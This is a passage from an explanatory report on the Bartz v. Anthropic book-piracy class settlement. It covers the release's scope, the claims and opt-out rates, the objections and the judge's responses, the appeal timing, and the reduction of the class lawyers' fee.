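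The release takes effect later than the duty to destroy the files. Under paragraph 1.15, the effective date comes one business day after the time for appeals runs out or any appeals end. Appeals that concern only lawyers' fees or service awards don't delay it. Pawlak's *Bartz v Anthropic* (2026), an article for academic authors, gave 19 August as the end of the appeal period, which would make 20 August the earliest possible effective date. Class Counsel's *Status Report* (2026) recorded that no class member or objector had appealed in time, although lawyers had filed two notices of appeal. Payments could not begin before the effective date, so the plan to send money in November implies that the class's lawyers thought that date had passed.

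### The same book in three situations

For Bartz's thriller *The Herd*, one of the listed books, the release ended the owners' claims over the 2021 and 2022 downloads and any claims over training on the book before the cut-off in August 2025.

(The agreement gives every book the same download date, 10 August 2022, for deciding whether its owner registered it in time. The Authors Guild's single cut-off was therefore right for the settlement, even for books that Anthropic took only from LibGen in 2021.)

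If Claude gave a user a long passage from *The Herd*, the owners could sue, even if Claude produced it before August 2025, because the agreement releases no claims based on a model's output. They would still have to show that the passage infringed their copyright, and a short quotation might not. They could not use the suit to recover damages for the earlier downloading or training. There is no evidence that Claude has reproduced long passages from the book.

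If Anthropic copied *The Herd* again in 2026, the owners could sue over that too. The release covers nothing that happened after 25 August 2025, the day the parties signed the term sheet. (The agreement covers conduct on that day, though Alsup's opinion says the release does not.) Anthropic couldn't use the payment as a defence, because paragraph 1.29 says the release is not a licence to torrent, scan or train on any copyrighted work.

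Using a book without a licence is not always illegal. If Anthropic downloaded the book from a pirate library again, the owners would have a strong case under Alsup's reasoning. If it trained a new model on a scan of a copy it had bought, it would argue fair use and cite his order. For most owners, a court would have to decide that question afresh. The question could arise in practice because Anthropic keeps its scans, and any new training run that includes them makes new copies.

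In the agreement, Anthropic did not admit that it had acted unlawfully, and the owners did not concede that it had acted lawfully. To the extent the law permits, nobody can use the agreement in another case as evidence that Anthropic is liable.

### Requests for deletion, credit and licences

Some class members wanted the settlement to change how Anthropic builds and runs its models. One objector, Hale, asked for AI models to be deleted, and another, DesJardins, wanted Anthropic to stop training on scanned books. Others proposed licensing schemes or asked for Claude to credit its sources.

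Martínez-Olguín overruled all these objections in her order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, writing that they went "beyond the scope of this Settlement and the remedies attainable thereunder". She pointed to the destruction of the pirated files and to Anthropic's statement about its commercial models. She also noted that owners had kept their claims over outputs and future harm. She counted the destruction as a benefit to the class when she set the lawyers' fee.

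Her answer is more convincing about licensing than about deletion. A judge can approve or refuse a class settlement but generally can't add a business arrangement that neither side agreed to. A licensing scheme would also have needed terms for future training, which the parties had deliberately left out. On deletion, she relied partly on a statement by Anthropic that nobody had tested at trial. Even so, rejecting the deal would not have given Hale the desired result, because the case would have gone back to a trial about the pirated library.

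One objector, Story, complained that the release was "overly narrow in scope" because it freed Anthropic only from liability for past conduct. Martínez-Olguín replied that a narrow release helps class members because they keep their right to sue over future misconduct. They do keep that right, but an owner who wanted to prevent Anthropic from training on a scanned book would have to file and win a new lawsuit.

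## Why were more than nine in ten listed books claimed?

The claims rate rose from about 55 per cent to more than 91 per cent around the 30 March deadline, probably because large publishers claimed thousands of books at once. Smaller owners also had good reasons to respond, because the payment was large, they could look up their books on a list, and most had received a letter or an email. But the rate is the share of books claimed, and the share of owners who filed was probably much lower.

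### How the count rose

| Date in 2026 | Claims | Works claimed | Share of the Works List |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 January | 56,798 | 161,691 | 33.5% |
| 19 March | 99,450 | 264,809 | 54.9% |
| 16 April | 119,876 | 440,490 | 91.3% |
| 14 May | Not reported | 447,576 | 92.8% |

The January figures come from The Romance Studio's *Anthropic Settlement Tracker*, and the March figures from Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's motion for final approval. The firms rounded the March rate down to 54 per cent, and most reports repeat that figure. The May total comes from the final approval hearing, as reported in Holloway's *Anthropic Settlement Clears Fairness Hearing*, a news summary for the Alliance of Independent Authors.

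The Association of American Publishers (AAP) repeated the May figure of 92.77 per cent when it welcomed the court's approval in July. Martínez-Olguín used the April figure in her approval order, writing that the rate had reached "at least 91.3 percent".

The 119,876 in April counts claims, not claimants. Jennifer Keough of JND, the settlement's administrator, titled the declaration behind it "Regarding Claims Received".

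Between mid-January and 19 March, each new claim added an average of 2.4 works to the total in the table. Over the next four weeks, 20,426 new claims added 175,681 works, or 8.6 each. The higher average suggests that the later claims came from a different mix of owners. On 19 March the lawyers had told the judge that they still expected some of the largest class members to claim, and those members' claims appear to explain the increase.

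Part of the jump may be due to delays in processing claims. Holloway says the smaller rise between April and May happened because the administrator was still processing claims, not because owners had filed after the deadline. The March count may have lagged for the same reason, especially if some forms listed thousands of books.

Few people expected claims to cover so many of the listed books. In early April, after the deadline but before the new count, Writer Beware predicted that claims would fall far short of covering the whole list. A month later, the site added an update acknowledging that it had been wrong.

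### What the rate measures

A book counts as claimed if any one of its owners files a claim. Suppose a publisher owns rights in 20,000 listed books that nobody else has claimed. By filing a single form for all of them, it raises the claims rate by about four percentage points, even if none of its authors file. If all 20,000 authors then file too, the number of claims rises by as many as 20,000, but the claims rate stays the same.

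Penguin Random House told authors in its *Bartz v. Anthropic Copyright Settlement FAQ for Authors* (2026) that publishers could not file for them and that each side had to submit its own claim. But the Authors Guild pointed out in its *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) that a publisher's claim still gets the author paid. An author with an active publisher therefore had less to lose by doing nothing than a self-published author, who had nobody else to file.

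The published counts don't show how many works were claimed by publishers, by authors, or by both. JND must have this information, because it told each claimant in its September summaries who else had claimed the same title.

The available information suggests that publishers account for most of the claimed works. AAP says the class covers hundreds of thousands of works belonging to its member companies and their authors. In *Bartz v. Anthropic Fairness Hearing* (2026), posted the day of the hearing, Authors Alliance noted that some large publishers hold rights in tens of thousands of works and had presumably claimed them. It concluded that the percentage of owners who responded was "likely more modest" than the percentage of works claimed.

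Authors and other small owners probably filed most of the 119,876 claims. There are too few publishers to account for more than a small part of that total, unless many publishers filed separately for each imprint.

A rough calculation suggests that only a modest share of individual owners may have filed claims. JND sent 506,194 potential class members notices that did not bounce, and it had received 119,876 claims by mid-April, or about 24 per cent of that number. The percentage is only a rough guide, because some people on the mailing list may not have owned rights to any listed book, some may have appeared on it twice, and some claimants may have heard about the settlement without getting a notice. Even so, it is hard to see how close to nine in ten owners could have filed.

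### How owners heard about the settlement

Anthropic had no list of the people whose books it had downloaded, so JND built one. The approval order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California lists the sources JND used. More than 170 publishers sent contact details, as did the Authors Guild, the science fiction writers' association and the Authors' Registry. JND added data from the Copyright Office, the ISBN agency Bowker and commercial sources such as Amazon, then searched the web for owners it still had not found.

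The publishers' help was especially valuable because they pay their authors royalties and so tend to have working addresses for them. Major publishers had until 10 November 2025 to hand over these details, according to the Authors Guild, and JND was to send the notices by the end of that month.

JND found addresses for 594,945 potential class members, who were connected with all but 86 of the 482,460 works. It sent 419,985 letters and 293,515 emails, so many people got both. About one in six letters came back, and about one in thirteen emails failed. After resending some of the returned letters, JND counted 506,194 people whose notice had not come back as undeliverable. Together, they were connected with 480,114 works, or 99.5 per cent of the list.

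The 99.5 per cent figure has the same weakness as the claims rate, because it counts a book as reached even if only one of its owners was. The notices reached about 85 per cent of the people JND tried to contact, which is still a good result. Martínez-Olguín cited guidance from the Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research body, that treats 70 to 95 per cent as reasonable.

JND wrote repeatedly to owners who did not respond. For example, it mailed Donald Passman, an entertainment lawyer in Beverly Hills, the full notice on 1 December 2025, a reminder postcard on 9 March and, after the claims deadline, a further notice for owners who had not filed. None of the three was returned to sender.

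To reach owners whom the mail might have missed, JND bought space in trade publications such as Publishers Weekly and Writer's Digest and in general ones such as The Atlantic and The Globe and Mail. It sent a press release to about 5,000 news outlets in the United States and Canada. Its online advertisements appeared more than 100 million times on Facebook, Instagram, Reddit and Google's advertising network, followed by 44.6 million reminders. By 19 March, more than a million people had visited the settlement website, almost 11 for every claim filed by then. Many of them must have been authors who searched the list and did not find their books.

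Writers' groups and literary agencies told authors about the settlement. The class's lawyers named 15 organisations that helped, including the Society of Authors in Britain, the Writers Union of Canada and the agencies Creative Artists Agency and WME. The Authors Guild held a webinar in October 2025 where two of the lawyers explained how to fill in the claim form. Writer Beware directed its readers to the Guild's step-by-step guide. The Guild says it made an "aggressive push" to remind authors as the deadline approached.

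The campaign worked less well for owners who did not read English. The settlement website has a French version but no Spanish one. Laura Esquivel, the Mexican author of *Like Water for Chocolate*, told the court that she could not understand the notice and had learned of the settlement from a friend on 10 February, the day after the opt-out deadline.

### How an owner filed a claim

The claim forms and the list of works went online at the start of October 2025, so an owner had almost six months to file. An author with one novel from a large publisher would have gone through roughly these steps:

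1. Search the list by author, title, publisher, ISBN or ASIN.
2. Open the form on the website, or download a paper copy and post it. An owner with several listed works could put them all on one form.
3. Say whether anyone else owns rights in the book and give their contact details. Penguin Random House published an address and a dedicated email account for its authors to enter here.
4. Accept an equal split of the payment with the publisher, or propose a different one.
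5. Choose how to receive the money.

The fourth step saved many authors a lot of trouble, because those who accepted the equal split did not have to find an old contract or work out what it said about lawsuits. Owners of textbooks and other educational works could not use the equal split and had to state in good faith what share they thought was right.

The lawyers told the court that the plan for dividing the money "ensures an efficient process to encourage a high claims rate". In a joint declaration quoted in Lieff Cabraser's *Class Plaintiffs File Proposed Plan for Notice and Distribution Phase* (2025), the Authors Guild and four other writers' groups praised two features in particular, the one-step process that let authors file for themselves and the optional equal split.

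Owners who got stuck could call or email the class's lawyers, who staffed a phone line during business hours. The lawyers say they spent thousands of hours helping owners, and that one owner called their help a "lifeline to this whole claim filing process".

The claims deadline moved only once, from 23 March to 30 March, so the extension can't explain much of the turnout. The opt-out deadline moved three times, from 7 January to 14 January, then to 29 January and finally to 9 February. Owners who had opted out could rejoin the settlement until 9 March.

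### Comparisons with other class actions

The Guild contrasts the 91.3 per cent with a typical class action rate of "around 10 percent" but gives no source. Writer Beware puts normal participation "below 10%, according to some estimates", but doesn't say whose estimates.

In their March motion, the class's lawyers cited a settlement with the mortgage company Ocwen, where a judge had called a claims rate of 9.26 per cent "higher than average", and one with the contact lens seller 1-800 Contacts, where another judge had considered 13.7 per cent high. The lawyers chose cases that made their own rate look good, so these two are not a fair sample. But the judges' remarks do suggest that rates around 10 per cent are not unusual.

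A class member named Story argued that the claims rate did "not bode well for full participation". Story objected in January or earlier, when owners had claimed only about a third of the works, and by April the count had risen enough to make the objection out of date. Martínez-Olguín responded by citing a case against New York City with a claims rate of 86 per cent, which the judge in that case called "magnitudes above the average".

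These comparisons mix two kinds of rate. The Ocwen figure is the share of 9,374 class members who filed, around 870 people, while the Anthropic figure is the share of books claimed. Ocwen's 9.26 per cent is better compared with the rough 24 per cent calculated above, which is about two and a half times as high. Owners therefore responded strongly by the usual standards, though at far less than nine times the normal rate.

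### Which causes mattered most

Money was probably the main reason. Writer Beware lists the unusually large payment first among its reasons for the turnout, ahead of the publicity and the work of authors' groups. Even an author who had to give half to a publisher could expect well over $1,000 for filling in a form.

Publishers stood to receive much more. A company with 20,000 listed books and a half share in each would be owed close to $30 million. The class's lawyers noted that the class included "large corporations who have a duty to maximize shareholder value", and it would have been very odd for such a company not to claim. Because the claim rate counts books, a fairly small number of companies could account for most of it.

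The fixed list made it easy to act on that incentive. Owners could find out in a minute whether they were covered, and a publisher could compare the list with its own catalogue.

Direct notice was necessary but can't have been enough by itself. JND's first notices had gone out by early December, and six weeks later owners had claimed only a third of the works. Some people may have put off the form until the deadline was close. The March reminders and the Guild's campaign encouraged them to file.

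The effect of the authors' groups is harder to measure because their campaigns ran at the same time as JND's reminders. The campaigns may well have prompted many of the 20,426 claims that arrived after 19 March. They are less likely to account for most of the 175,681 extra works, since that averages about 8.6 works per claim, more than an ordinary author has.

### Does a high turnout mean that owners liked the deal?

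When the claim rate was still about 55 per cent, the class's lawyers wrote that owners had "voted overwhelmingly to accept" the settlement and that "the class has spoken". Martínez-Olguín agreed in July, calling the response "overwhelmingly favorable".

Filing a claim is weak evidence that an owner approved of the settlement, though. The deadline for opting out passed seven weeks before the deadline for claims. Once the opt-out deadline had passed, an owner who thought $3,000 was too little could either claim it or get nothing, and would lose the right to sue either way. At least one owner, Houghton, both claimed and objected, arguing that the list of works was unclear.

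The turnout does show that the process worked. Judges have to consider whether a settlement distributes money effectively, and a deal that pays the owners of more than nine in ten listed works easily passes that test, even if every one of those owners wanted a larger sum.

The number of opt-outs is better evidence of what owners thought, because those who opted out gave up a share of the settlement. By the deadline, JND had received 350 valid opt-outs covering 1,802 works, or 0.37 per cent of the list. Most came late; in mid-January, The Romance Studio counted only 86, covering 208 works.

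Owners knew they had a choice. According to the class's lawyers, outside companies spent heavily to persuade owners to leave the settlement and sue, sometimes making misleading claims. Few owners left, which suggests that most preferred a certain payment to a lawsuit. They may not have thought the payment was fair, since leaving made sense only for someone prepared to sue one of the world's leading AI companies.

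An opt-out removed the whole book from the settlement, so some of the 1,802 opted-out works may have had a co-owner who would rather have been paid. An author on good terms with a publisher might have hesitated to opt out for that reason.

A few more owners tried to opt out after the deadline. Martínez-Olguín granted requests from Esquivel, who had suffered a stroke soon after hearing about the settlement, and her nephew and co-author, Jordi Castells. Authors Alliance reports that their requests concerned six works. The judge refused the others, including Passman, who had asked his publisher about the settlement in April but did not try to opt out until 30 June.

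Far more works had no response than had an owner who opted out. The number of unclaimed works fell from 41,970 in April to 34,884 in May. Bad addresses explain little of this, since there were only 2,346 works for which JND had failed to reach anyone. Even if the May total included all of those and all 1,802 works that owners had withdrawn, more than 30,000 works would remain that no owner had claimed although a notice had apparently arrived.

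A letter that isn't returned may still have gone to the wrong person, or to someone who took it for a scam. Some authors will have died without heirs who look after their books, and some publishers will have closed. The published counts don't break down the unclaimed works by age or publisher, so they can't show how many still had an owner who would have wanted the money.

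## What did objectors argue, and why did the judge approve the deal?

Martínez-Olguín could only approve or refuse the settlement, not raise the price, add books to the list or rewrite the rules for sharing the money. Most of the people who wrote to her wanted changes like these, which largely explains why every objection failed.

### The test

Judges in the Ninth Circuit decide whether a class settlement is "fair, reasonable, and adequate", not whether someone could have negotiated a better one. They check for signs that the class's lawyers colluded with the defendant. They also consider how strong the class's case was, whether the class might have lost its status before the end of a trial, how much evidence the two sides had exchanged, what experienced lawyers think of the deal, and how class members reacted.

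Only class members can object, because a settlement legally takes nothing from people it doesn't bind. In practice, this rule shut out many of the people with the most to complain about. Authors Alliance observed in *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Receives Final Approval* that the most substantial objections came from "people outside the settlement looking in".

One of those people was Lea Bishop, a professor who asked for 15 minutes at the hearing and permission to use visual aids. Martínez-Olguín denied the request in *Anthropic order April 8* (2026) because Bishop was not in the class.

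### The hearing on 14 May

The same order moved the hearing from 23 April to 14 May. The court had found objections that arrived earlier in the year but had not yet been added to the docket, the public list of filings. Martínez-Olguín also told the clerk to unseal dozens of letters from objectors. At least six were still sealed on 20 April, according to Authors Alliance's *Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

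Writer Beware reported that in March the class's lawyers had counted 41 objections, only 32 of them from class members. By July the judge had received 54 "objections or comments". Pawlak (2026), in *Bartz v Anthropic Granted Final Approval by the Court*, put the number of objections at 53. At least three people wrote in support of the deal, but the judge's list of overruled filings includes two of their letters, presumably by mistake.

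Seven objectors spoke at the hearing for two minutes each, and James Bartolomei, a lawyer for several objectors, had five minutes. Authors Alliance summarised what they said. Stacy Werner, an attorney and the author of seven books, argued that the deal neglected independent authors and publishers. Victoria Pinder and Natasha Grace complained about books that shared a registration. Matthew Chase spoke about pseudonyms, and George Tombs about unregistered books that he believed Anthropic had used for training. Robert Jacobson thought $3,000 was too little and said nobody could work out a fair share without knowing how Anthropic had used each book. Ramsey Hootman asked why authors should accept a single payment if Anthropic would go on profiting from their work.

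The class's lawyers took the complaints about missing books as a compliment, a sign of how much people wanted to be in the settlement. The complaints are fair evidence that $3,000 was attractive, but they don't show that the list of books was right.

Most of the judge's own questions were about the lawyers' fees, the payments to the three named authors and the reserve for future costs. The Next Web's *Federal judge holds back on Anthropic's $1.5bn author settlement* (2026) reported that she wanted more detail on the fees and the authors' payments before she would sign. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Final Approval of Class Settlement Hearing in Bartz v. Anthropic recap* (2026), in her written order that day she instead gave the class's lawyers a week to submit a new draft of the approval order "substantively addressing objections". She also let Anthropic file up to two pages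 on why she should refuse late opt-outs, and told the objectors to send nothing more.

Some observers thought the deal might be in trouble. Ars Technica, in a story that Currier excerpted on a copyright blog, wrote that objectors had "seemingly persuaded the court to at least entertain" their pleas. The judge considered the objections but left the settlement's terms unchanged.

The class's lawyers had argued that many objections broke procedural rules, but Martínez-Olguín also refused to dismiss them on that basis. She said that the court had been slow to docket some, and that the lawyers had known about others and chosen not to file them.

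### Did the notice push owners towards claiming?

Alsup's own findings gave some support to the four objectors who attacked the notice. In November 2025 he found that the settlement website had a button for filing a claim but none for opting out. He wrote that the lawyers had engineered a process "steered toward submitting claims and steered away from opting out", and he had the site taken down until they fixed it, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup orders Bartz v. Anthropic class website IMMEDIATELY disabled*. Alsup (2025), in *Third Order on Status Report re Class Notice*, added that the site's summary of the case implied that nobody could opt out, and that a shared link could take a copyright owner straight to the claim form.

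The class's lawyers later cited Alsup's orders as evidence that the notice was fair. One objector, Chinonto Chakanga, argued that the orders showed it was unfair. According to Authors Alliance, his argument was that Alsup had ordered the lawyers to give opting out "equal dignity" with claiming, but never found that they had done so. Chakanga also pointed out that thousands of pages of evidence stayed sealed until 21 January 2026, which left owners 19 days to read them before the final opt-out deadline. At the hearing, Bartolomei added that the settlement website had never carried Alsup's fair use order. He asked for another 35 days because owners needed the order to judge what a lawsuit might be worth.

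Martínez-Olguín overruled all of these objections. In her order for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she wrote that the court had reviewed the notice several times and given the lawyers precise instructions. The notice gave the range of possible damages and told owners they could opt out. Owners had more than the 35 days the court's guidance requires, and they could read the fair use order on the court's website.

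The judge changed some of what the lawyers had written for her, though. The winning side commonly drafts an order for the judge to edit, and the lawyers had filed a version, *Proposed Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026), on 30 April. They wrote that the notice gave "equal dignity" to claiming and opting out. The signed order mentions both options but omits that phrase. The lawyers also wrote that notices reached at least 99.5 per cent of potential class members. She changed this to the owners connected with 99.5 per cent of the works, which is what the administrator had reported. She explained neither change, but both make the order more accurate.

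Her answer on timing seems good enough to me. Alsup's fair use order already quoted many of the messages that an owner thinking of suing would most want to see, and it had been public for more than seven months when the opt-out deadline passed. But it was less realistic to expect novelists to look for it on a court website, and adding a link to the settlement site would have taken almost no effort.

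### Books that were not on the list

More people complained about the Works List than about anything else. The order names 29 authors and companies who objected to the list and 20 who objected to the amount, including several who objected to both. Eight of the 29 were Italian publishers. Others were authors who had never registered their books or whose publishers had failed to register them.

Chase and Grace objected instead that the lawyers might have missed books that met all the conditions. Chase argued that the lawyers' method failed authors who had followed the Copyright Office's practice on pseudonyms, and self-published authors whose names did not neatly match the list. Grace asked for a procedure for authors to submit titles they thought the lawyers had wrongly left out.

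Martínez-Olguín replied that people outside the class could not object, and she relied on Alsup's reasons for closing the list and requiring registration. She stressed that anyone with an unlisted book could still sue.

That right could be valuable to the owner of a registered book that is missing from the list by mistake, but it is worth much less to the owner of an unregistered book, who can't ask for statutory damages. Rejecting the settlement would not have helped that owner, because the class Alsup certified for trial also excluded unregistered books.

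Grace's procedure might have helped a few people, but it would also have reopened the list after Anthropic had agreed to a price on the understanding that the list was final.

### Several books under one registration

Pinder objected that the settlement treats each registration number as one work, even though the Copyright Office sometimes lets authors register several books together. An author who registered four novels separately gets four payments, while an author who registered the same four as a group gets one. This objection was harder to answer, and Martínez-Olguín barely addressed it.

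Authors Alliance first reported that Pinder had more than 40 self-published novels under a single registration, but in its account of the hearing it mentioned four novels on the Works List under one number. Four is probably the relevant number, because the settlement pays only for listed books. At about $3,100 a work before costs, counting the four separately would have brought her about $12,400 instead of $3,100.

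One class member told the judge that this method undercounts the eligible works, according to a Courthouse News report that Currier (2026) excerpts in *Authors, publishers near final approval of $1.5 billion Anthropic copyright settlement*. The objection may well be right, because the Copyright Act sets statutory damages per work, not per registration. At a trial, Pinder could have argued for a separate sum for every novel.

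According to Pinder, the class's lawyers told her that counting the novels separately could give her a "windfall". Their April draft said that any author could register a book individually. Pinder called that non-responsive, and she was right. She had used a lawful procedure, and an author filling in a registration form had no reason to expect that it would later determine the compensation for piracy.

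The signed order omits the lawyers' answer and offers little in its place. Martínez-Olguín grouped Pinder's objection with the requests to add books and overruled them together because "only works included on the Works List are in the Class". In a footnote about another objector, she explained that using registration numbers avoids duplicates and gives a definite count. She did not discuss whether four novels under one number count as one work or four. A non-lawyer commenting on Writer Beware's article about the approval noticed that this issue got far less discussion than the others.

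The judge's reasoning would be sound if three of Pinder's novels were not on the list, because she could still sue over them. But Authors Alliance reported that all four were on it, in which case she gave up her claims over four books in exchange for payment for one.

A better argument for the lawyers' method is that the fund was fixed unless the list passed 500,000 works, so each extra share for Pinder would have come from other owners. Breaking up every group registration would also have meant rechecking the list to see which books Anthropic had downloaded. These reasons suggest the rule was practical, but they don't make it fair to Pinder.

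### Would publishers have the advantage over authors?

Bishop (2026), in *Objection to Motion for Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, argued that the money "belongs to authors" and that the plan would divert most of it to publishers. For ordinary trade books, this overstates the diversion, because the default is an equal split and an author with no publisher keeps everything. Her criticisms of the process were stronger. According to Authors Alliance, she argued that the special master had built his career representing publishers, that the class's lawyers would not help authors negotiate with their publishers, and that publishers would get some of the money forfeited by authors who never responded.

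James Sills, for example, reported that the academic publisher Elsevier wanted 88 per cent of the payment for one of his books. Because educational works can't use the equal split, an author like Sills has to negotiate or go to the special master. Another objector, Ruden, complained that the process had no place for authors' agents.

Martínez-Olguín replied that before appointing the special master, Theodore Cheng, the court had checked his credentials and his statement that he had no conflicts of interest. She found in general terms that the dispute process was fair, but did not discuss agents, forfeited shares or the lack of help for authors. She listed Sills's objection among the requests for other remedies and did not mention the 88 per cent. Nobody can appeal against Cheng's decisions, so any mistake he makes will stand.

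Some of these worries came up again on 27 October, when the Textbook and Academic Authors Association, which is not a party to the case, wrote to the judge. Its executive director, Kim Pawlak, said that about three dozen claimants had asked it for help. According to the summary of the letter in PayAuthors' *Textbook and Academic Authors Association tells the Bartz judge* (2026), some publishers were claiming 85 to 95 per cent of the payment for a textbook. Many authors had no copy of their contract and could not afford a lawyer, and the website where they had to respond lost their changes. Pawlak asked the judge to make sure that nobody lost a share over a technicality.

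The letter suggests that others had experiences like Sills's, though three dozen people are few compared with nearly 120,000 claims, and the publishers may have contracts that support their figures. The judge had not ruled on the letter when PayAuthors published its summary.

### The late opt-outs

After the 9 February deadline, ten owners or groups of owners asked to leave the settlement, and Martínez-Olguín let two of them leave. The test was "excusable neglect", meaning a good enough reason for being late.

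Jordi Castells's late claim was easier to excuse than that of his aunt, Laura Esquivel. He never received the notice, heard about the settlement from her, and sent in his form a week late. Esquivel did not send hers until 30 March, but the judge accepted her stroke and her trouble with the English notice as reasons for the delay.

The class's lawyers wanted the judge to refuse both requests for now because Esquivel and Castells had not shown that the other owners of their books agreed. Esquivel replied that the settlement did not require anyone's agreement. The *Bartz et al v. Anthropic PBC notice* supports her, since it warned owners that a book would leave the settlement "if another rightsholder for your work opts out your work". Martínez-Olguín did not adopt the lawyers' condition.

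Anthropic had good reason to want the deadline enforced, because anyone who opts out of the settlement can sue it. Writer Beware mentions the company's "effort to block late opt-outs" and notes that Esquivel and Castells were already among about 100 authors and publishers suing Anthropic separately.

Martínez-Olguín rejected Donald Passman's request to opt out, filed on 30 June. A stamp on a notice in his papers showed that he had received it on 13 May, almost seven weeks earlier. She added that letting an owner leave months after the deadline would undermine the finality of the settlement. Passman had asked her to treat his filing as an objection if she would not let him opt out, but it was too late for that as well. The other seven had given no adequate excuse.

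### Why she approved the settlement

Martínez-Olguín signed the 23-page approval order on 20 July. She saw no sign of collusion. None of the money could go back to Anthropic, and the company had kept its right to challenge the lawyers' fees. Judges are wary when a defendant promises not to challenge the fees, because the class's lawyers may have accepted less for their clients in return.

She also relied on the risk that the owners would lose at trial or lose their class status. Both sides knew the evidence well when they settled. The lawyers' draft lists 20 depositions and more than 80,000 documents. She gave weight to the lawyers' opinion of the deal and to the small number of opt-outs.

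Ruden had asked the judge to make the parties go to trial. Quoting an earlier case about LinkedIn, the judge wrote that some class members may "evaluate the risks differently", but that this does not prevent approval. She rejected the objections to the amount for the same reason. She also rejected the requests for other remedies and reduced the lawyers' fee.

I find the risk of losing at trial the judge's most convincing reason for approving the deal. Her answers to the objections about group registrations and the division of money between authors and publishers were the weakest. Neither objection would have been a strong reason to put nearly half a million works at risk in a trial, but both deserved a fuller reply.

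### The class member's appeal

No class member appealed by the 19 August deadline, but on 31 August the court docketed a document from Werner titled "Objector's Request to Appeal/Intervene in Appeal". According to Writer Beware, she objected to the exclusion of unregistered books, the size of the payments and the lawyers' fees.

A timely appeal against approval would have postponed the effective date, so a single objector could have held up everyone's money, possibly for years.

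Class Counsel told the judge on 2 September that Werner's document was not a notice of appeal and that she had posted it on 25 August, six days after the deadline. They said any notice she filed now would be late, and that the judge could deny the request without further argument.

Writer Beware was less sure that it was too late. It cited the novelist Courtney Milan, who had been following the docket and noted that the court had told Werner to file again in the proper form. Milan thought that payments might be delayed, perhaps substantially, if Werner did so in time. Federal appeal rules let a trial judge extend the deadline if someone asks within 30 days after it passes and shows good cause or excusable neglect, so Werner had until 18 September to ask.

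The two appeals that law firms filed on time concerned only fees, so they did not delay the effective date (Mealey's, *Firms Appeal Attorney Fee Portion Of $1.5B Copyright Settlement With Anthropic*, 2026). *The Bartz settlement is in the books* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) gives that date as 20 August, and Class Counsel reported that both sides agreed it had passed.

The same blog predicted payments by 17 September, because the agreement allows 28 days from the effective date. But the class's lawyers chose a later date, as the agreement also allows. On 15 September, according to PayAuthors, Martínez-Olguín approved a notice on the settlement website that the first payments would be made by 15 November. She had received Werner's document two weeks earlier. In a filing on 23 October, also summarised by PayAuthors, the parties moved the expected date to the week of 23 November.

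It is unclear whether Martínez-Olguín ever ruled on Werner's request. After the final notices went out on 13 November, the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website still listed the first payments for the week of 23 November and had no mention of an appeal against the approval.

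## What were the lawyers paid, and why did the judge cut their fee?

Martínez-Olguín awarded $101,561,111 to Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, the two firms that represent the class. That is about 6.8 per cent of the $1.5 billion, and about a third of what they had first requested for themselves and three other firms. The other three got nothing and have appealed. Anthropic pays the same total regardless of the fee, so the money the judge cut went to the owners of claimed books.

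### From 25 per cent to 6.8 per cent

The settlement agreement let the class's lawyers ask for up to 25 per cent of the fund, or $375 million, plus expenses, and the notice to owners gave the same limit. On 4 December 2025 the lawyers asked for $300 million, as the Daily Journal's *Class counsel request 20% fee in historic $1.5B Anthropic deal* (2025) reported the next day. Of that, $225 million was for themselves and $75 million was for the three other firms.

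Anthropic opposed the request, and Alsup attacked it in a memorandum a few days before he stepped down. On 19 March 2026 the two firms lowered their request to 12.5 per cent, or $187.5 million, and left out the other firms.

In March the lawyers reduced their request from $300 million to $187.5 million, a cut of 37.5 per cent. Some press reports say they originally asked for $375 million, but the court filings show that they never did. Money 105.5's *Judges’ critique leads to 50% cut in atty fee demands*, for example, describes the March request as half the original one. The $375 million figure comes from the limit in the notice, which was 25 per cent of the settlement. The law firm Bricker Graydon's *Good News for Anthropic Class Claimants* (2026) makes this clear, although it too calls the 25 per cent a request.

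### Two ways to set a fee

A judge can award the lawyers a percentage of the money they won for their clients. In the Ninth Circuit, the usual starting point is 25 per cent. This method is simple, and it gives lawyers a reason to seek a larger settlement because their fee grows with it.

The other method starts with the lodestar, which is the hours the lawyers reasonably spent multiplied by their hourly rates. The judge can then apply a multiplier to reflect the quality of the work, the result, the difficulty of the case and the risk of not being paid. Judges may use either method, and the Ninth Circuit encourages them to check the fee using the other method.

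According to the approval order from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the two firms had worked about 22,491 hours by 1 December 2025 and expected to work another 11,891 by February 2027, mostly on getting the settlement paid. They charged between $550 and $2,250 an hour. For all the hours worked and expected, the lodestar (hours multiplied by hourly rates) came to $27,082,963, an average of about $788 an hour.

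Martínez-Olguín chose a multiplier of 3.75:

$27,082,963 × 3.75 = $101,561,111

The table compares the award with the alternatives, using the same estimate of hours throughout.

| Fee for the two firms | Amount | Multiple of the lodestar | Average per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lodestar alone | $27.1 million | 1 | $788 |
| Award, July 2026 | $101.6 million | 3.75 | $2,954 |
| Request, March 2026 | $187.5 million | 6.92 | $5,453 |
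| Their share of the December 2025 request | $225 million | 8.31 | $6,544 |
| Limit in the agreement | $375 million | 13.85 | $10,907 |

### Why a percentage looked like a windfall

The Ninth Circuit has warned that the 25 per cent starting point may be little help for a "megafund", which usually means more than $100 million. The size of such a fund can depend more on how many people the defendant harmed than on how well their lawyers worked. The parties here agreed on about $3,000 a work, so twice as many eligible books would have doubled the fund to $3 billion without doubling the lawyers' work on fair use.

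Anthropic made much the same argument when it opposed the fee. The class's lawyers, Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, answered in *Plaintiffs’ Reply in Support of Motion for Attorneys’ Fees* (2026) that the list was long because of their own work. The original complaint was about Books3. They said Anthropic tried to limit the evidence to its commercial models and handed over the LibGen and PiLiMi files only after the lawyers filed several motions to force it to.

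This was their best argument. Books3 later dropped out of the class, so without the other two collections there might have been no class settlement. Martínez-Olguín wrote in a footnote that courts expect such work from any adequate class counsel and that it did not make a percentage fee less of a windfall. That seems a little ungenerous, but she could still reward the work through the multiplier, and 3.75 is near the top of the 1-to-4 range the Ninth Circuit has described as typical.

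### The lawyers' case for more

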